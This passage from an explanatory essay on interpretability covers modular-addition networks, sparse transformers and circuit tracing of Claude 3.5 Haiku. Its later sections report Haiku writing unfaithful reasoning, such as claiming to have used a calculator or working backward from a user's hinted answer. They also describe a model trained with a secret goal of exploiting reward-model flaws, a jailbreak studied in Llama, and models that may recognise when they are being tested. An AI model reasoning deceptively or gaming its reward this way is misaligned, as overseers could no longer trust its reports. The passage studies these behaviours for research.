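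Unofficial resellers are a bigger worry, because a paper that reports results for "Gemini" from one of them may describe some other model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the makers do not offer it. Researchers had used these services in 187 papers. At the three services tested closely, 11 of 24 endpoints failed a check of whether their answers had the characteristic style of the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues treat a failed check as evidence of a substitution but not as proof. They also found that Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly, while the resellers' supposed versions answered about 37% correctly.

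If the weights are public, an auditor can run a stricter test. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, so that chance affects both in the same way. The auditor feeds the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model to work out which token the copy would have chosen at each point. Some tokens differ because of rounding, but more than 98% matched. When a provider had stored the weights with only 4 bits each, the method detected this almost perfectly from 300 tokens. For a closed model, only the maker or someone else with access to the weights could run this test.

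### What an exact repeat can explain

Creel calls knowledge of one particular run "run transparency", which includes knowing about batches and silent updates. A person could know Qwen's design, code and weights perfectly and still not know why one of the 1,000 answers contained "New York City", because that depended partly on what other users had asked the server at that moment. To repeat that answer on an ordinary server, an engineer would need a record of the whole batch. On a batch-invariant server, the prompt, the settings, and the exact versions of the model, software and hardware would be enough.

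Exact repetition helps engineers debug a model. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice, they can reproduce the answer and test whether a correction prevents it. Exact repetition also lets researchers who change one word of a prompt and get a different answer be sure that the word caused the change, whereas on an ordinary server the cause might have been the load.

But a thousand identical biographies of Feynman don't show how the model retrieves his date of birth, or even that the server runs the model correctly. Qin and colleagues point out that a server could meet their definition of determinism while computing the same wrong scores every time.

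A model can still be understood if its outputs vary a little. Suppose rounding changed the factor −2 in the nine-number network to −1.99. For two 1s, the output would be 2 − 1.99 = 0.01 instead of 0, but "it detects exactly one 1" would still be a good description, and the explanation of how it does so would barely change. Similarly, a good account of how Qwen recalls a birthplace might let us predict that "Queens" and "New York City" have almost equal scores. It would then explain all 1,000 answers, even if we couldn't use it to predict which eight would name the city.

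## Modular addition networks: small models whose algorithm has been worked out

Nobody can fully explain how a model of Qwen's size recalls a birthplace, but researchers have come much closer to fully explaining small networks that do addition modulo a prime number. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that one such network had learned and tested whether the network really used it. Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability.

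### A late jump in accuracy

Adding modulo p means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues chose p = 113. Their network received two numbers from 0 to 112, scored each of the 113 possible answers, and picked the highest-scoring one. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

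The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its attention layer combined information from the two numbers, and a layer of 512 neurons processed the result. The network's stated dimensions imply about 227,000 weights, which would take about 63 hours to read at one per second.

Training made 40,000 passes through the examples. The network soon answered the training questions perfectly but did badly on questions it had not seen, so it had memorised answers without learning to add. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen ones suddenly rose to nearly 100%. This late jump is called grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues had reported it in 2022 in networks trained on similar tasks.

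### Adding with angles

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found treats numbers as positions on a circle. It has three steps, in which w stands for 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency:

1. **Turn each number into an angle.** The number a becomes the angle wa, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. It does the same for b. The frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle.
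2. **Add the angles.** Two standard identities give the cosine and sine of the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
3. **Score every possible answer.** The score of answer c is cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc), which equals cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Because p is prime, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the highest score goes to the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

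For example, take p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1. The angle for 5 is 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The angle for 4 is 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give the sum a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. These belong to the angle 102.9°, which is the angle for 2. The scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
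|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The network would answer 2, which is right, since 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2.

One frequency is enough in principle, but with p = 113 some wrong answers score almost as highly as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network avoids near-ties by adding up the scores from five frequencies. A wrong answer may do well at one frequency, but only the right answer gets the maximum score at all of them. If the five had equal weight, the totals would include these:

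| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Off by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| Off by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| Off by 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

A person with a calculator could work through this method for one question in an afternoon, which makes the explanation "simulatable" in Lipton's sense. The network itself is not simulatable, because nobody could work through its 227,000 weights in that time.

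### Testing whether the network uses the formula

The two nine-number networks showed that matching answers prove little about how a network works, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the formula inside the network.

The researchers first split the patterns in the weights into waves of different frequencies. The weights that represent the input numbers could have contained 56 frequencies, but only six were large, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores.

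The researchers then removed parts of the network or replaced them with the formula. They measured the effect on the loss, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the right answer. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would produce a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss on unseen questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
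| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the five frequencies from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

Removing the five frequencies made the network do worse than guessing. With only those frequencies left, it did slightly better than the intact network, presumably because the rest was mostly noise and leftovers from memorising. These tests are strong evidence that the network adds with angles, though the formula doesn't reproduce its scores exactly.

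A replacement test would be much weaker by itself. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks trained on modular addition with many wrong answers in the training data. Some of these networks were right only 0.40% of the time, yet an idealised model built from the wave patterns in their weights was right 95.8% of the time. The weights contained traces of a good algorithm, but these traces did not determine the networks' answers. Someone who tested only the idealised model would wrongly conclude that the original networks add well. Removing parts of the original network, as Nanda and colleagues did, helps guard against this mistake.

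The formula also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the five frequencies worked on their own during training. They found that the network began to build the algorithm after about 1,400 passes, long before its accuracy on unseen questions jumped. From about 9,400 passes, the network lost most of what it had memorised, and the jump in accuracy came during this stage. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, probably caused the loss, because the algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised list.

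### Clocks and pizzas

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that equally accurate networks can add in different ways. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, and called the method Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock and a second method the Pizza.

Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying cosines and sines. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and finds which slice it falls in. This needs only absolute values, which neurons can compute easily because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

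When the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where it is hard to tell which slice it is in. The Pizza's score for answer c is therefore the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. In the example with p = 7 and k = 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 would score 0.90 instead of 1, and the right answer to 5 + 2 would score 0.22. A Pizza network makes up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%.

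"The Clock and the Pizza" tests for the Pizza algorithm by measuring how much the right answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs. The measure runs from 0 to 1, with low values meaning strong dependence. A network with fixed attention, which always weighted the two inputs equally, got 0.17, while one with ordinary attention got 0.85. For the first network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had thought only of the Clock might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit.

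The method also depended on the network's settings. As Zhong and colleagues gradually turned fixed attention into ordinary attention, networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched later. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods, and many used neither, since only about 34% of the one-layer transformers represented numbers in patterns close enough to circles to count as either.

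### One algorithm or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that, at a more abstract level, all these networks carry out the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

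A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks do something similar with overlapping groups. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on its own circle, and neurons with different frequencies respond to different groups. The right answer is the one the groups have in common. The researchers found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. They also proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of p.

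In December 2025, several of the same researchers challenged the distinction between Clocks and Pizzas more directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. The two types also looked almost identical across hundreds of newly trained networks. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

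This criticism mostly concerns the middle of the calculation. Nanda and colleagues' tests of the final scores still stand, but their account of how the network combines the two angles is less certain. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared must also differ in some way, since one scored 0.17 and the other 0.85 on the same test. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. For example, two programs can both sort a list alphabetically but take different steps to do it.

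### Explaining a network and explaining its type

Even networks with the same architecture and training data differ in ways that matter to an explanation. Nanda and colleagues trained four more copies of their network, changing only the random seed. All four learned to add with angles, but they used different frequencies:

| Network | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Original | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
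| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

The description "it adds angles on several circles" fits all five networks and helps predict what a sixth will probably do, but it does not identify which frequencies an engineer would have to remove to break a particular network. For example, removing frequency 14 harms the original network, but the network from seed 1 does not rely on that frequency. Someone has to examine each network's weights to find this out, as with AlphaFold 3 and its rebuilds.

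*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly explains where the differences come from, based on simpler networks without attention. At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. The paper proves that, in a simplified version of training, one frequency in each neuron grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron. This frequency is one that starts out strong and whose input and output waves are already well aligned. The random seed therefore largely determines which frequencies the network ends up with.

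Their proof assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) tries to explain why training produces waves, using statistics of the training data. Together, these papers begin to provide algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, though only for small networks on one task.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed measuring how well people understand a network by how much work it takes them to prove that it is accurate. Someone who understands the network's mechanism can rule out many cases at once instead of having to try every input.

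Suppose the nine-number network had thirty inputs instead of two, still with h1 = max(0, sum), h2 = max(0, sum − 1) and output h1 − 2·h2. To prove that the output is positive only when exactly one input is 1, a person could check more than a billion rows. But someone who notices that the output depends only on the number of 1s needs to check only 31 cases, from no 1s to thirty.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks did this by giving larger numbers much more attention and copying the number that received the most. Raising a number by one multiplied its attention by about 3.4. The researchers wrote computer-assisted proofs that used different amounts of this explanation:

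| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less work than the first and guarantees almost as much. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker. The explanation leaves out small, irregular parts of the network, and a proof has to cover the case where the resulting errors combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues consider this a major obstacle to proofs about larger models.

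An explanation is good if it leads to a proof that is both short and informative. Length alone is a poor measure because it takes no work to prove that a network is at least 0% accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge mechanistic explanations, therefore treats compact proofs as a test of both simplicity and accuracy.

By this standard, the work on modular addition had a gap. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out that earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons but not how the neurons turned one into the other, so those researchers had to run the layer on every possible input to confirm what it did.

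Yip and colleagues found that the neurons in Pizza networks approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Students learn to estimate such an area by filling it with thin rectangles, and each neuron in effect contributes one rectangle. With w again standing for 2πk/p, the area is:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

Each neuron has its own value of φ, which shifts its wave along the circle. The right-hand side is the familiar score for answer c, multiplied by a constant. The explanation shows why the shift in each neuron's output is almost exactly twice the shift in its input. It also let the researchers bound the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers. He and colleagues later found the same doubling in their networks. They describe the neurons as a majority vote, in which each gives a noisy signal and the noise cancels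 out because the shifts are spread evenly around the circle.

### Language models trained to be readable

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to understand, much as SCHUFA designed a score that people can add up. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

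They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do each one. To test a circuit, they froze everything outside it at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to end a piece of text in Python with the right quotation mark, which can be single or double but must match the opening mark. The circuit for this has only nine connections. An early layer produces two signals. One detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

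Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or, if it is inside another list, two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model write one bracket when it needed two, and the complete model failed this way when they tested it. They also made it write two brackets for a simple list by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list.

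Predicting new mistakes like these is an especially convincing test of an explanation, because a merely plausible one would be unlikely to predict them. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may count brackets in a similar way.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, though easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

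They also tried to use sparse models to study ordinary ones by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate activity between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other mark. The results are preliminary, and a second experiment with a different signal had a weaker effect.

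A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. This brings sparse models closer to being decomposable in Lipton's sense.

### Will these methods work on large models?

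Critics of this research usually object that success with toy tasks reveals little about models that write essays or software. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised the field more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour people should not expect to reduce to a few simple mechanisms.

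The researchers accept much of this. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of progress applied to only one task. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, and they chose tasks that looked simple. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

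Modular addition was also easier to study than a chatbot's tasks. Mathematicians already knew several ways to do it, which helped researchers recognise the cosines in the network, whereas there is no known formula for writing a good essay. Researchers could also check an explanation against all 12,769 possible inputs, which is impossible for a chatbot because nobody can list every prompt.

Even with these advantages, it took more than two years of further work to challenge the distinction between Clocks and Pizzas. McCracken and colleagues still could not explain why some networks without attention switch from about p/2 frequencies to only a handful when they gain a second layer. They saw such open questions about a task that people understand so well as a sign that the field urgently needs better tools.

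Small models are still useful despite this objection, because researchers can test their methods on them and find mistakes more easily. Some of the tests also work on larger models. A researcher can remove a supposed mechanism from a large language model, or predict an unusual error and check whether the model makes it, without understanding the rest of the network. Researchers rely on such tests to support explanations of particular behaviours in commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

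## Claude 3.5 Haiku: partial understanding of a model outsiders cannot open

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Unlike the fully open Olmo 3, it has secret weights, but Anthropic's researchers have explained parts of some of its answers in unusual detail. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes their method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) applies it to Haiku.

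### A substitute built from features

Like the networks for modular addition, Haiku is a transformer with attention layers and layers of neurons. Neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

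Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, with 30 million units called features, to imitate Haiku's neurons. They penalised it for using many features at once, so on average only 235 are active for each token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it and working out what they have in common, such as a reference to Texas.

The imitation had a normalised error of 21.7%, where 0% would be an exact copy, and errors build up from one layer to the next. The researchers also replaced the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model with features. In a test that left out easy words, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's only 50% of the time.

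For each prompt they study, the researchers correct for these errors by using Haiku's own attention patterns, which set how much each word draws on earlier ones, and by adding whatever the features missed as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as Haiku for that prompt. Because the correction guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the two networks work in the same way.

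### A graph of one answer

The next step is to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one output. Each arrow has a number, the activity of one feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to another. The numbers on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

For example, suppose a "say Austin" feature switches on when its input exceeds 1. A "Texas" feature with an activity of 2 and a connection weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2, and a "say a capital" feature with an activity of 1 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 0.5. The total is 1.7, so "say Austin" is on. According to the graph, suppressing "Texas" would leave only 0.5 and switch "say Austin" off.

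Real graphs can have millions of arrows, even for short prompts. Keeping only the most influential features, about a tenth of the total, loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows may still remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand into a diagram people can follow.

Finally, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features inside Haiku. For example, they asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Haiku answered Sacramento. Haiku therefore used the state as an intermediate step, though the graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

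The method can also reveal things researchers did not expect. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had guessed that Haiku would find the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted features for a new final word in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with that word in 70% of cases.

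The researchers chose their labels and groups before they ran these tests, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But they usually tried changes at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also sometimes had to push features far beyond their normal activity, such as setting the "synonym" features to six times their usual level to make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym. The tests are good evidence that these features influence the answer in roughly the predicted direction, but weaker evidence that the graph's details are right.

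### Two routes to 36 + 59

Addition is the best-understood of Haiku's skills in these papers, because the researchers could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, they found that Haiku works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately:

- **Rough size.** Features for "near 36" and "near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit.** Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5".

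Another path has intermediate precision. Together, these paths point to 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for the pair of digits works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Haiku needs such features because a single unit cannot recognise a sum directly. Suppose a unit adds a contribution from each of two numbers and switches on if the total is positive. To detect sums of 5, it would have to switch on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also switch it on, although neither equals 5.

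The researchers then suppressed features to see how the answer changed:

| Features suppressed | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |
| The pair "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" | Spread over a range of about five numbers |

Suppressing either digit changed the answer's last digit but not its rough size, as the graph predicted. The exact digits are harder to explain. An answer of 98 would make sense if Haiku had added 9 to itself, but by the same logic suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92.

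Haiku uses the same feature outside arithmetic. It was active in a list of academic references, just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

### Haiku's own explanation

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They also traced how it produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying.

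Haiku's reply is correct as arithmetic and partly correct as a description of what Haiku does, since Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9. The two accounts differ on the tens digit. Someone who adds in columns needs the carried 1, because 3 + 5 is only 8. In Haiku, the features for "near 92" stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the last-digit features, so the rough size did not depend on a carry. Haiku doesn't seem to need a carry, although the graph is incomplete and its error nodes could in principle hide one.

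Haiku's explanation of how it adds is post-hoc in Lipton's sense. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights produced right answers. A pupil could still learn to add from Haiku's explanation, but an engineer trying to fix a mistake in Haiku's arithmetic would look for a carrying step that probably isn't there.

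The same problem can affect the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the calculation that actually produces the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases:

| Problem | Haiku's written reasoning | Calculation found in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | Gives 0.8 | Haiku computes the square root of 64 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | Says it used a calculator | No sign of any calculation |
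| The same cosine, which Haiku must then multiply by 5, with a user's suggestion that the result is 4 | Gives 0.8 for the cosine | Haiku divides the suggested 4 by 5 |

Haiku had no calculator, and the correct cosine is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Haiku changed its steps in the cosine problem to reach the new answer, but it still gave the correct square root. The researchers chose these problems because they already suspected what they would find, so the examples show that unfaithful reasoning occurs but not how common it is.

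### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples in their paper come from these successes, and even they capture only a small fraction of what happens inside Haiku. They found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because the substitute had no features for the planned words.

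The largest gap is attention. A graph shows what information attention moves from one word to another, but not why Haiku moved it. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed little except that features marking option B as correct had promoted that answer. It did not show how Haiku recognised 1945 as the right year.

Later work has filled part of this gap. In the November 2025 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that features for detecting harm combined with a refusal feature to draw attention away from the right answer. Suppressing only the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

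Haiku refused to write malware when the request was disguised with jumbled letters and capitals. The researchers could not trace how it had recognised the request, because almost everything in the graph above those words was an error node.

Human labels are another source of error. Even with addition, where every case can be tested, the researchers at first mislabeled the feature for the pair 6 and 9 as "the sum ends in 5". Labels for vaguer ideas such as refusal are presumably less reliable. Features can also be narrower than their labels. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve.

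The work takes skilled people a lot of time. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can find the key mechanism in under ten minutes when the method works, but Ameisen and colleagues say that the graphs take considerable time and effort to understand. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an academic overview, also notes that labelling and grouping features takes a lot of manual labour.

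### One prompt at a time

Each graph describes a single output for a single prompt. The error nodes and attention patterns differ for every prompt, so the graph for a prompt about Dallas may not apply to one about Denver. Creel's objection to simulatability, that one input reveals only one path, applies here too.

Similar prompts can have quite different graphs. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They concluded that it used much the same mechanism each time, with shared features for the idea of an opposite and separate ones for the language. But only 10 of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual appeared in all three simplified graphs.

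A general account would have to describe how features affect each other for any prompt. The substitute's weights should in principle provide this, but Ameisen and colleagues found them hard to read directly. The substitute has millions of features, and many pairs have strong connections that never matter because the two features are never active together.

The researchers had more success when they considered only the features active in two-digit addition, where most of the connections made sense. Their account of addition therefore comes closer to describing a general skill than their account of the Dallas question does. But the skill is narrow and still complicated, with 2,931 features playing a prominent part even in the smaller 18-layer model. Researchers have produced far more complete analyses of small networks that only do modular addition.

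### Checking the work from outside

Outsiders can repeat some of the tests on Haiku by typing questions. For instance, they could change the suggested answer to the cosine problem and see whether the written steps change. They can't suppress a feature or trace a new prompt, because both require the weights. Anthropic published interactive versions of its graphs, so readers can judge whether the labels fit the passages and whether the simplified diagrams are fair, but they have to trust Anthropic about the graphs themselves.

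However, they can test the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for making attribution graphs of popular open-weight models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed it with the group Decode Research. Researchers can use it to compute a graph, explore the graph in a browser and test it by changing features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a newer library from outside Anthropic for training the substitute networks.

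The interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a task for which researchers already had a good explanation. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used GPT-2 Small, an old open-weight model, and the unfinished sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Michael Hanna and colleagues had shown in 2023 that certain neurons in this model promote years after the first date and suppress earlier ones.

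Goodfire's substitute for GPT-2 had 589,824 features and predicted the same next token as GPT-2 59% of the time. Many of the features were relevant, including several that promoted larger numbers, but overall the results were less tidy than those of Hanna and colleagues. One of the most influential features promoted 62 even when the first year ended in 90, and another promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire suggests this may be partly because it selected features using only one prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues had combined many.

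In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise all earlier circuit tracing for relying on ad hoc human interpretation of what each feature does. Their system is meant to replace this manual work by grouping and describing features automatically. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) that drew harmful advice from the model.

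A simpler approach is to give a language model the feature descriptions and ask it to group them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this for 100 questions like the one about Dallas and found the intermediate step in 97. They also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and had a language model pick out those worth examining by hand. Automation makes it practical to study many prompts, but it cannot recover anything the substitute failed to capture.

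These studies support the method more than they support the findings about Haiku, which may work differently from GPT-2 or Llama.

### Studying neurons directly

Some researchers now doubt that a substitute is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that he and much of the field misread the early evidence for superposition. That evidence came partly from InceptionV1, an old image model, where people could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata blames weak research tools and flaws in the model's design. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

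A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons can be described concisely and their activity predicted. If this holds for models like Haiku, researchers could study the original network and avoid the 21.7% error and the uninterpretable error nodes.

Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis, and it remains disputed. The Information calls the research controversial in its headline, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, and reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it. Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, researchers would still have to explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

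### Internal analysis in safety work

Anthropic hoped from the start that circuit tracing would help find dangerous behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to have a secret goal of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers. One flaw was a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. A feature representing these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

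But the researchers knew about the goal in advance, and the substitute's training data included documents describing the flaws. In a real audit, nobody would know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite probably miss a dangerous calculation, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

Partly for such reasons, large companies have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems. In a talk about this decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, cited Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. A model that can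 tell might behave well only during tests.

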